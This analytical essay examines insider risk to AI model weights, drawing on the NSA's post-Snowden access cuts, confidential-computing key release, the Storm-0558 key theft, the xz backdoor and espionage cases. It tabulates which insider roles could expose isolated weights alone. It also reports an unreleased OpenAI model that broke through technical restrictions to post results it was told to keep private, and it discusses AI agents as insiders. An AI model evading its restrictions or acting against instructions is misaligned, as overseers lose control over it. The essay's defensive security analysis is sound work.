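That August the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a conference in New York that the agency was "reducing our system administrators by about 90 percent". He argued that machines could do much of their work better, including transferring data and securing networks, and that automation would leave fewer people with access to secrets. The agency said the effort had begun before the leaks and had sped up since, according to a Reuters report that Equipo Nizkor reposted as *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access*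 (2013).

Alexander had already announced a second change. An administrator could now access or move key information only with another administrator present, and only a team of two could enter a server room. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013) noted in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that Alexander warned the rule would take time to spread because there were some 15,000 sites to fix.

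Schneier (2013) doubted that the cut was possible. That August, in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, he asked whether anyone knew an administrator who believed that 90% of the job could be automated, and argued that computer systems need trusted people to run them. Two weeks later, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, he nonetheless called limiting the number of trusted people "the best defense" and complained only that Alexander was doing it too late. The two positions are compatible because having fewer trusted people is safer, but an organisation still needs enough of them to keep its systems running.

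Congress later required an audit of the NSA's reforms. That audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), examined seven of the 40 measures the agency had begun after the leaks. The NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 were complete.

The auditors found that the NSA had sorted administrative access into tiers, counted its administrators and removed privileges from users who did not need them. But it had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users, who have more access than normal work requires. It also had not reduced the number of data transfer agents, who are allowed to move data on and off its systems with removable media. The NSA had recorded both reductions as complete.

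This happened partly because the agency did not know how many such people it had started with. Officials had tracked privileged users in a spreadsheet that they no longer had, and their list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In the summer of 2013 the NSA removed privileged access from a group of users and made them reapply by email. This gave it a usable count, but it reported that count as a reduction instead of using it as a baseline for making one. The number of privileged users then rose steadily. In early 2014 the agency made all data transfer agents reapply too. It received fewer requests than its unsupported estimate of their number and declared the reduction complete, but the number of agents rose over the next 12 months.

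The NSA's managers replied that the leaks had required them to put speed ahead of planning, and that no organisation can eliminate insider risk. They called their progress "a good news story". The auditors agreed that the risk could not be eliminated but maintained that the agency could have done more.

The numbers in the declassified audit are blacked out, and its category of privileged users may not match Alexander's 1,000 administrators, so it can't show how close the NSA came to a 90% cut. In *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* (2017), Schneier quoted the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who suggested that an adversary might have deliberately damaged the lists to hide who else had access like Snowden's. She also suggested that the agency might be hiding the records or might never have had them.

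By then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had released hacking tools believed to have come from the NSA. The source of the leak is not publicly established, so the leak is not evidence of whether the cuts worked.

An AI developer could easily repeat some of the NSA's mistakes. It may not know who has access before it starts cutting access, and engineers will ask for exceptions, often with good reason. But the NSA only withdrew permissions, which an official could restore by approving an email. Restoring plaintext access to isolated weights would take new approved code or a change to the key release policy. NSA analysts also needed to read the agency's documents, while almost nobody needs to read a model's weights. An AI developer should therefore find it easier to keep access low, although the number of people in controlling roles could gradually grow in the same way.

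Isolation also partly answers Schneier's objection. He observed that Snowden's job required access to many computers, which let him read everything on them. An enclave lets an administrator maintain a machine without being able to read the weights of the model running on it. In 2013, a commenter on Schneier's essay asked why the NSA did not encrypt files so that its administrators handled only unreadable data.

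### Whether a developer watches the people who remain

A small group is cheaper to supervise. Schneier estimated that two-person control can double personnel costs, which a company might accept for a dozen engineers but not for several hundred. He also thought that if Snowden's superior had received a notice of every download, the NSA would have caught him well before he fled.

Limiting access to a few people doesn't ensure that they are supervised, however. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that by 2016 the NSA still had not fully introduced the technology to monitor its privileged users. It had only partly implemented two-person controls in its data centres, and the auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Two years later, the agency's own inspector general still listed two-person access among its significant unresolved problems (Nextgov,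 *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds*, 2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same weakness again.

These failures happened at the NSA, an agency with many sites and ageing procedures, and a developer with a dozen people to supervise has a much easier task. But the NSA had not finished fixing them after six years, even with a recent disaster to motivate it, orders from its director and auditors checking its work. An AI developer under commercial pressure may have less reason to persist. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2026 that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

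Monitoring also has to detect a theft before the weights leave the company. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, xAI discovered Li's alleged copying in a routine security review after he had left. xAI alleges in its complaint that he deleted system logs and renamed and compressed files to hide the copying. A company can ask a court to order the return of stolen documents, and may limit the damage if it acts quickly. A review that finds a theft of weights a few weeks later may help identify the thief, but by then the copy is outside the company's control.

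### Which insiders isolation stops

If the enclave works and its approved code is not malicious, isolation keeps the weights from cloud and storage administrators, engineers who maintain the serving software, researchers who can only send prompts, and any outsider using their accounts. It works against a patient spy as well as an angry employee, as long as neither gets the key. This is a substantial benefit, especially against staff at cloud providers, whom the developer doesn't hire and can't easily vet.

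The benefit depends above all on having no other readable copies in training, in backups or with partners. If 200 people can still read the weights on a training cluster, isolating the inference servers protects the weights from cloud administrators and serving engineers at those sites, but not from those 200 people. Before claiming that only a dozen people can expose a model, a developer would need to find every readable copy and count the people who can reach each one.

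It would also have to keep that count current, which the NSA failed to do, and include people in controlling roles who have never opened a weight file. Even then, the argument assumes that the people who remain are no more likely to expose the weights than they were before.

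## The people who can still expose the weights

People in controlling roles can expose the weights by changing the approved code or the key release policy, without opening the weight file themselves. How much one person could do alone depends largely on how the policy identifies approved code.

A strict policy lists the measurement of each program that may receive the key, so someone must edit the list at every update. A looser policy accepts any program with the company's signature. Engineers can then update the loader without changing the policy, but whoever controls the signature almost controls the key.

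### What each role can do alone

The published designs do not list these powers by role, so the entries below are inferences from them. The entries assume that at least two people must approve every source code change.

| Role | What the person can change | Enough alone? | Record left | How soon others could notice | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave code author | The loader's source code | No, if review is compulsory | A change under the author's name | During review, or perhaps months later if review misses it | A reviewer |
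| Reviewer | Whether a harmful change goes ahead | No, because someone must first write the change | An approval under the reviewer's name | When someone else next reads the code | Another reviewer or an outside auditor |
| Build system operator | The finished program, without touching the source | Yes, if the build server signs whatever it builds | Build logs, which the operator may be able to edit, and the program itself | Before release if someone rebuilds and compares, otherwise possibly never | Whoever does the independent rebuild |
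| Release signer | Which program carries the company's approval | Yes under a loose policy, no under a strict one | An entry in the signing log, or nothing if the signer has copied the key | Quickly, if someone matches signatures to approved releases | The policy administrator |
| Key release policy administrator | Which code, or which person, may receive the key | Yes, unless edits need a second approval | A policy edit and a request for the key | Within minutes, if edits alert someone else | A second approver |
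| Holder of emergency access | Potentially any of the above | Usually yes, because emergencies call for speed | Use of the emergency account | At once, if the alarm reaches someone else | Nobody beforehand, though colleagues can revoke the access later |

Anyone who obtains the key also needs the encrypted weights, which may not be hard to get if they are in ordinary cloud storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could take the encrypted weights and keep them until they can be decrypted, for example after a later compromise of the key service.

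If someone has already copied the encrypted weights outside, a single release of the key would be enough to expose them. An alert five minutes after a policy edit might identify the culprit, but it would come too late to protect the weights. A limit on outgoing data would not help either, because only the key would still have to leave, and it is tiny. A developer therefore has good reason to protect the encrypted file too, and to keep it away from the people who control the key.

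Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when an enclave needs the key. Keeping it offline would suit a model that a few researchers use occasionally, but would be harder for a public service that constantly starts new machines, each of which needs the key.

Code authors pose more risk than the table suggests. They look weak there because someone else must approve their work, but an author can leave a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, and an accomplice who controls the host machine could then exploit it. The source history would show who wrote the line but not why. An intruder who takes over an engineer's workstation can also add code under that engineer's name, so the history may point to someone innocent.

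The build operator and the signer may be the same person in practice. In Anthropic's design, the build server signs programs, so anyone who can tamper with it can get a tampered program signed. A company that lists its build operators and signers separately should check whether its systems keep those powers separate.

### How approving differs from reading

Someone with ordinary plaintext access can copy the weights they can read. A corrupted loader can expose far more, because the same loader can serve many models. A key can also expose many copies of a model if it protects them all, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies.

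A developer that considers only theft will underestimate the harm that people in controlling roles could do. The loader handles prompts and answers, so a corrupted version could record what customers write, change the answers they receive, or run a different set of weights. A policy administrator could stop the service by refusing the key to every legitimate enclave.

People who can still expose isolated weights usually leave more evidence than an administrator who copies a readable file from a machine they control, which may leave very little. Code changes, approvals and policy edits each carry an account name and a time, and a well-run company stores these records where the person cannot delete them. This favours isolation, since a dishonest employee has to alter something that colleagues can inspect. However, a record prevents theft only if someone checks it before the altered program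 runs or the key service releases the key.

### What the designers leave unprotected

The companies that promote hardware isolation acknowledge most of these gaps. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its confidential computing documentation, lists threats the technology does not protect against. They include a malicious guest image (the software that starts inside the protected virtual machine) supplied by the model provider, "a compromised attestation or key-release administrator", vulnerable code inside the virtual machine, and physical attack.

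NVIDIA's document describes an AI company supplying a model to run in another organisation's data centre. The AI company has no reason to steal its own weights, so a malicious guest image mainly endangers the customer, whose prompts it could record. But a dishonest employee of the AI company may well have a reason to steal them, and could corrupt the same image to leak them. The exclusion therefore matters for insider risk, even if NVIDIA was thinking of the risk to the customer.

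NVIDIA's remedy is to divide responsibility. The model provider defines the release policy, and a separate key-release authority holds the approved measurements and enforces the policy. By default, that authority does not administer the host or the virtual machine. This division removes some opportunities to expose the weights, but the authority could still approve the wrong measurements. NVIDIA says high-assurance deployments may also need source review, an outside audit or evidence from reproducible builds.

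A company other than the developer or the data centre operator may supply the software that starts the virtual machine, requests the attestation and takes the measurements. NVIDIA trusts this supplier to do this correctly. The supplier's engineers may therefore have as much influence over the weights as some of the developer's own staff.

The design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic includes the systems where engineers write and build the enclave program in its threat model. It lists risks from engineers' workstations, the build machine, the templates used to create build machines, and the outside tools installed on them. It also covers third-party software in the enclave, such as code libraries, and recommends including as little of it as possible and auditing what is included.

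An independent rebuild is the best check on the build operator, but it can miss some tampering. Building an enclave usually takes several steps. A compiler turns the source into a program, another tool bundles the program with its supporting software, and a last tool packages and measures the result. Every step must be reproducible, or someone could tamper with a step that the comparison does not cover. If both parties use the same tampered compiler, their builds will match because both contain the same malicious code.

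Compromised tools are a realistic concern. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security conference talk, which showed that the setup for one enclave technology downloaded its build tools over an unencrypted connection. An attacker with sufficient access to the network could have substituted malicious tools and harmed the enclave without holding any role at the developer.

### How far one stolen signing key reached

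A single signing key can give an attacker a great deal of access. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, used a key stolen from Microsoft to read other people's email. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes the intrusion in its official inquiry, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token, and the mail service admits anyone who presents a valid one. With the signing key, the intruders could make their own tokens without anyone's password. They entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

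The intruders could have taken far more. The Board found that the key, combined with a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts only. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the developers of its mail system wrongly assumed that a software library checked which accounts each key was for. The system therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key for business and government mailboxes too.

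Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped that year after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert to notify the responsible teams that an old key was still active. The Board concluded that the key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys or had set up such an alert.

In mid-June 2023 the State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice the intrusion when it spotted unusual access to its mail. It was helped by an alert it had written for a log that came only with a premium licence. Microsoft initially assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took ten days from the department's warning to discover that someone was signing tokens with its key.

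This was an outside intrusion, and there is no public evidence that an employee took part. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider stole the key when it was created. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The case shows how much access a signing key can give, but not how often insiders steal one.

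For an AI developer, a stolen release-signing key would be dangerous for similar reasons. The thief could sign programs elsewhere without leaving a record in the company's signing log, and the key would keep working until someone replaced it. A mistake in the software that checks signatures could also let the key authorize more than the developer intended.

But to unlock the weights, the thief would still have to run the signed program on genuine hardware and request the decryption key. A key service with a strict policy would refuse, because the program's measurement would not be on its approved list. If the policy were loose, the service might release the key, although its log would show the request. The hardware supplier's attestation key is more like the one Microsoft lost, because whoever holds it could forge the evidence the key service relies on.

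### People the headcount misses

Microsoft kept its signing system in an isolated environment. Employees needed background checks, dedicated accounts and hardware security tokens to reach it. Someone counting the people who could expose the signing key would probably have counted only the employees with this access.

Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that operational errors let key material leave that environment, and that the intruders used an engineer's compromised account to find it in a separate debugging environment. The company first said the key had leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory taken when it fails. It corrected this in March 2024 because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It also has no logs of the theft, so the hypothesis remains unproven.

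The Cyber Safety Review Board adds that the engineer had joined Microsoft when it bought the networking company Affirmed Networks in 2020. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then issued login details that allowed the device onto its corporate network. If Microsoft's account of the theft is right, the attackers reached one of its most powerful keys through an engineer whose job had nothing to do with signing.

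On-call engineers at an AI developer could be in a similar position. If the loader fails at night, someone must restore the service, and may have permission to turn on debugging or go back to an older version, which may contain a known flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave can decrypt the weights with debugging turned on, the weights can probably be decrypted outside the enclave too. A company may give these permissions to a whole rota of engineers, most of whom never use them.

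Administrators of the identity system decide which login belongs to whom and who counts as an approver. An administrator who can reset a reviewer's login, or add a new account to the approvers, could supply both approvals for a change. Such systems already attract intruders. The group behind a series of intrusions in 2009 sought out the engineers who developed account login code, and Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to that group.

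Even managers who can't sign anything themselves can tell a signer to do it, set a deadline that leaves no time for a proper review, or move a stubborn reviewer to other work. Their influence depends on whether staff can safely refuse an order, which no access list will show. RAND requires a way to report senior officials to someone outside the company, which addresses part of this problem.

The headcount should therefore include anyone who could use the powers they already have to make the key service release the key to code that nobody else has properly checked, including staff at suppliers and cloud companies. There is no public count for any AI developer, but a company that starts with a dozen authors, reviewers and administrators could easily count twice as many people once it adds managers, identity administrators and the on-call rota. That would still be far fewer than hundreds, so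 the larger count weakens the argument for isolation but doesn't defeat it.

### When AI agents write the code

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks, now write most of the code at some developers. Fortune (2026) reported in January that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, AI writes between 70% and 90% of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

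These figures cover the whole company, so we can't tell from them who writes its enclave code. The loader is small and should change rarely, so Anthropic could reasonably have people write it by hand. If agents write it, fewer people will hold the author's role, but whoever directs the agents could still ask them for a harmful change.

More of the protection then depends on review, which is already under pressure. According to Anthropic, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers must still check all the extra code. It expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep pace. Hurried reviewers are more likely to approve changes they have not understood.

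Anthropic also has its model, Claude, check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. In a review of past incidents on its claude.ai service, the company found that checking every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, all of which people had missed. But those bugs were accidental, and Claude might catch a smaller share of flaws that someone has deliberately hidden.

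Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, was much more optimistic. According to the summary of a June 2026 conference talk, he forecast that software would stop shipping with security bugs within two to five years, because every build system would run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. If he is right, an engineer could no longer pass off a deliberate flaw in the loader as a mistake nobody had spotted. But Clinton works for the company that sells the model, and nothing in the summary supports the date. Eliminating bugs also would not stop a policy administrator from changing the rule openly.

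An automated reviewer can be attacked too. Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside code may contain material designed to mislead AI reviewers. If the same model writes and reviews the loader, one weakness could affect both steps. A developer can reduce this risk by using a different model for review and keeping a person responsible for final approval.

An AI agent may also act as an insider. RUSI's 2025 commentary *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer, argues that the definition of an insider works equally well for an AI system if "entity" replaces "person". Outsiders can subvert such a system, and Martin and Mercer expect an AI insider to be harder to detect than a human one.

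Some evidence supports the concern. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model with instructions to keep its benchmark results private broke through to the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and later put it back into internal use. The incident shows that an agent can act against its instructions and get past technical restrictions, but not that any agent has tampered with enclave code or tried to release weights. Transformer also raises the possibility that a malicious employee could get a well-behaved model to hand over its own weights.

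Bribes or threats against relatives would not work on an AI agent as they do on an engineer, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and tampering with that model could affect every change the copies write. The company cannot run a background check on a model, but it can test the model on many planted flaws before trusting it, which would be hard to do with a person.

A draft by Thiergart and colleagues would let agents write and run experiments, including code that has not passed full human review, in confined environments on the wider network, away from the weights. Only tested and signed code could run with direct access to the weights, so an agent could write a change to the loader but not deploy it. Because the loader is small, the developer could also require two engineers to read every line of it, even if that is impractical for the rest of its code.

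## Whether the remaining people become more valuable targets

According to the concentration argument, isolation may make people in controlling roles more likely to betray the company, contrary to the assumption behind the case for isolation. An adversary can learn who holds these roles, and each of these people is more useful to the adversary than an ordinary employee used to be, because hardly anyone else can expose the weights. The adversary therefore spends more money on each of them, applies more pressure or waits longer, and each becomes more likely to give in.

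The first two steps hold up fairly well. Whether the third does depends on the adversary. There is almost no direct evidence for the last step, so the best available evidence comes from cases of convicted spies, robbed cryptocurrency owners and one prolonged attack on free software.

### Whether the names can stay secret

Outsiders can often work out who signs a developer's releases, even if the developer refuses to say. Engineers describe their jobs on LinkedIn, speak at conferences and put their names on papers, and few of them specialise in enclaves. Engineers also move often between AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished, so someone at a rival company probably knows who used to do what.

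Finding out where people live may not be much harder. In April 2026, the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was attacked. Federal authorities said the suspect had a document listing names and addresses that supposedly belonged to AI chief executives and investors, Local News Matters reported. A release signer is much less visible than a chief executive, but a foreign intelligence service has far better ways of finding people than a lone attacker does.

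The names of the people who approve a release are hardest to hide from colleagues, because reviewers, managers and on-call engineers need to know them. One recruited employee could pass on the whole list, even without access to the weights. A criminal case against an OpenAI engineer suggests that this might take little effort.

### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives held leadership meetings and briefed government officials. The same model sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. The only charge is using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's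 *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan first found out who would be where. They say in the complaint that he used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars, the whereabouts of senior leaders, and meetings with outside partners, according to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*. In other filings, they say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times.

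If the allegations are true, Alfozan, an engineer with no authority to enter the room, was able to use an AI assistant to research the people who met there. He could probably have used it to learn who signs releases too, unless OpenAI keeps that information out of its internal tools. But he already worked at the company, and prosecutors say he wanted conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

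According to the complaint, OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. But in November, after the arrest, prosecutors said they had found more than 160 hours of recordings on his personal laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. They said many of the recordings involved "what may be trade secrets" and that he had uploaded some to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

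Prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they did not name, repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to a Saudi AI initiative. In May 2026 the royal appealed to his loyalty, telling him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. Alfozan agreed, but said he would not leave until his shares vested, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*. Prosecutors have not alleged that the royal asked him to record anyone. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so the royal's interest may have had more to do with his nationality than with his access. An adversary who chooses people by nationality will not necessarily pursue those in controlling roles.

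Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that nothing in the complaint establishes that the Saudi government directed him or took part. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his defence describes him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. William Pernik, one of his lawyers, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said Alfozan had booked his flight to Saudi Arabia in advance.

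In a November motion, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that the defendant was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence had wrongly presumed the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. A magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. By 3 December, prosecutors were asking at another court hearing for him to be sent back to jail, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

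### What a controlling role is worth to an adversary

Isolation makes the remaining people more valuable targets because it leaves an adversary fewer alternatives, not because they can hand over more. Before isolation, an ordinary employee with plaintext access could hand over a complete model. When 300 people can copy the weights, an adversary can move on from anyone who hesitates, but when only a dozen can expose them, it can't easily replace a person who refuses, so it has reason to offer that person more.

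Phil Venables, a former chief information security officer of Google Cloud, similarly said in the Journal article that concentrating so much value in a handful of AI companies makes them bigger targets. The reasoning should apply to individuals too, although Venables gave no figures and now invests in security companies.

Someone in a controlling role is a less valuable target if they need a colleague's approval to act. An adversary may then look for a software flaw or an unprotected copy of the weights instead, in which case isolation doesn't draw more attention to the people in those roles.

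### Five ways to work through people

Isolation affects each of RAND's five human intelligence methods differently. Adversaries have a harder time bribing or extorting the right person if they don't know who holds the controlling roles, but the names are unlikely to stay secret for long.

Isolation makes it slower for an attacker to place a candidate, because fewer job openings are useful and a team of a dozen may hire only once or twice a year. An engineer placed on another team could wait for a transfer, but that takes longer and may never succeed.

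The last two methods work through the organisation. In an organisational leverage attack, an adversary puts pressure on the company, for instance through a government that controls its licences or a supplier it can't do without. In organisationally approved access, the company grants the access. Isolation offers little protection if the company's leaders give in, because they can order staff to approve the code. RAND warns that security becomes much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

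Recruiters can also use the stories Nevo described, which they fit to an employee's beliefs, to hide whom they work for. An engineer who would report a foreign spy might help someone who seems to share their cause. This matters especially in a small team, where people may know they are targets, because that knowledge doesn't help much if the recruiter seems to be a friend.

AI companies already warn their staff about such approaches. According to Mint, OpenAI has told employees that outsiders may offer them money, listen in on them in cafés or try to seduce them, and Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. In one hypothetical training scenario, a stranger befriends an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground, where both have brought a child, and turns out to be a spy. The warnings show what security teams expect, but not how often anyone approaches AI staff or whether recruiters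 target particular roles. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses security threats, told the Journal, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but the article gives no evidence for the figure.

A case at Twitter is much better established. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's media partnerships for the Middle East, of spying for Saudi Arabia. He took bribes to pass on users' private data, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. The bribes were $300,000 in cash and a watch worth at least $20,000, according to the original complaint (Courthouse News, *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged With Helping Saudis Spy on Critics*). Prosecutors said a go-between had recruited him and a colleague, Ali Alzabarah. They believed Alzabarah was in Saudi Arabia, out of their reach.

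A state can therefore find and pay a useful insider at a technology company even when many employees have access. Abouammo did not run Twitter's security, and his job title would not have marked him as one of its most powerful employees. However, even small pieces of user data were useful, while an adversary can do little with isolated weights unless someone helps decrypt them.

### Whether more money buys more betrayal

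RAND assumes that a standard state operation has a budget of up to $10 million. Split evenly, the full amount would be about $33,000 each for 300 employees with plaintext access, or about $830,000 each for a dozen people in controlling roles. A real operation would not divide its money evenly or spend all of it on bribes, but isolation could still sharply raise the amount available per person.

Yet AI engineers are expensive to bribe. Alfozan's base salary was $385,000, and Li had sold about $7 million in xAI shares. A crime syndicate with the $1 million budget RAND assumes would have about $83,000 for each of a dozen people, less than a quarter of Alfozan's salary. It could offer one person the whole sum, but that person would risk losing their career and going to prison. A bribe would work better on someone with heavy debts, or on a contractor who earns much less.

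States may not be short of money for this work. RAND notes that once a state has built its infrastructure, each further operation costs far less than the total investment suggests. An intelligence service that was already doing everything it could to recruit the best-placed engineers wouldn't try much harder after the weights were isolated. The concentration argument is strongest for a state that had been spreading limited attention across many employees.

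Most known American spies volunteered. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, covered 173 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Of those who began after 1990, two-thirds volunteered and 80% received no payment. Compared with earlier spies, more of them had foreign ties and more were motivated by divided loyalties.

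These findings weaken the idea that an adversary can recruit more spies simply by spending more money. Isolation also removes many potential volunteers, because an angry engineer who can no longer read the weights has much less to offer. But about a third of the later group did not volunteer, and a person with strong loyalties may respond to an appeal that involves no money. The low payments in past cases are therefore not very reassuring if a state spends more time finding the right appeal for each of a dozen engineers.

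Herbig's study covers only people whom the authorities identified, and a volunteer who contacts a foreign embassy unaided is probably easier to catch than a professionally trained recruit. Some volunteers dealt with undercover FBI agents from the start, which helps to explain why so few were paid. The true share of recruited spies may therefore be higher than a third.

The study leaves out people who refused, which is a more serious problem for the concentration argument. Testing whether extra effort makes betrayal more likely would require comparing how often people gave in after weak and strong approaches, which isn't possible with a record of only successful spies. Most of the people in the study had also worked for the government or the military, where pay, vetting and loyalties differ from those at an AI company. In her 2017 update, Herbig extended the count to 209 people and argued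 for a broader view of espionage that includes leaks and the theft of trade secrets, which are closer to the cases at AI companies.

The same bias affects almost every case of bribery and recruitment. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The missing cases could include long efforts to recruit people in controlling roles or consist mainly of hacking, and public records can't show which.

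### Cheap bribes, kidnappings and patience

Criminals sometimes target less powerful employees. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customer records so they could impersonate the company and trick customers into sending them money. The criminals also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest.

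The theft affected 69,461 customers, but the agents had no access to passwords or to the private keys that control customers' funds. Low-paid staff had access to valuable information, so the criminals did not need anyone senior. An AI developer's support staff could also sell customer records, and isolating the weights would not prevent that, but these staff could not release the decryption key. If isolation works, a criminal who wants the weights can't get them through low-paid support staff and must pursue someone in a controlling role, find another route or give up.

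The stolen Coinbase records included home addresses and account balances, which could help a violent criminal choose a victim. Cryptocurrency owners are unusually exposed to this because one person can often hand over a key and lose everything within minutes. In May 2025, New York prosecutors charged two men with holding an Italian man in a Manhattan townhouse for more than two weeks and torturing him for the password to his bitcoin. Both men pleaded not guilty.

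A few months earlier, kidnappers in central France had seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, and his partner. Ledger makes devices that keep cryptocurrency keys inside protected hardware. The kidnappers cut off one of Balland's fingers and demanded a ransom from another co-founder before police freed the couple. The case shows that they were willing to use violence against someone whose name and wealth were easy to discover. Since they wanted money from a colleague, it does not show that they attacked Balland because Ledger's hardware was too strong.

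Jameson Lopp, a security engineer, keeps a public list of physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners, and it contains more attacks from 2025 than from any earlier year. He compiles it from public reports, so it misses attacks that victims keep quiet about, and many do. The number of wealthy owners has also grown, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that each owner faces more danger.

Among the controlling roles, the closest parallel to a cryptocurrency holder is a policy administrator or emergency access holder who can release the key alone. But an employer would probably notice a missing engineer and could revoke their access, whereas nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. Stolen weights are also harder to turn into money than bitcoin. A quiet threat against an engineer's relatives would suit a state better than kidnapping the engineer, because the engineer could keep coming to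 work.

Patient manipulation may be a greater danger to small teams than violence. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz Utils, a free compression tool used on many Linux computers and maintained mostly by one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin. Jia Tan did useful work for about two years. Meanwhile, other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained about Collin's slow progress and urged him to hand over some of the work. Collin, who had written openly about his mental health and limited time, eventually let Jia Tan publish releases.

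In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way into certain Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it the following month after noticing that logins on his test system were taking about half a second too long. He caught it before most Linux systems had adopted the new version. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

The xz backdoor is the closest public case to an attack on a controlling role. The attacker became one of the people who approved releases, rather than bribing one. The project's small size helped, because its one tired maintainer had nobody to consult about the newcomer. An AI developer would be harder to fool this way, since it would know its engineers' identities and meet them in person. But thousands of outsiders could examine xz, and even then the one who found the backdoor did so partly by luck. A developer that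 never shows its loader to outsiders can't count on such a discovery.

The xz attack shows that an adversary will sometimes spend years on a single position, which the concentration argument requires. But one case cannot show that small teams attract more effort in general. The attackers may also have tried larger projects and failed, or succeeded without anyone noticing.

### Choosing from a dozen people instead of hundreds

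Defenders of isolation can reply that valuable targets were always available. When hundreds of employees have plaintext access, an adversary needs to find only one who is in debt, angry with a manager or worried about relatives in a hostile country. Isolation limits that search to perhaps a dozen people, and there may be no such person among them. The extra effort an adversary puts into each person has to make up for having fewer people to choose from.

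This reply is strongest for adversaries who look for an easy recruit. It is weaker for a state that can create a weakness, for example by threatening someone's family or building a friendship over years. Such a state may care more about what a person can do than how easy they are to recruit.

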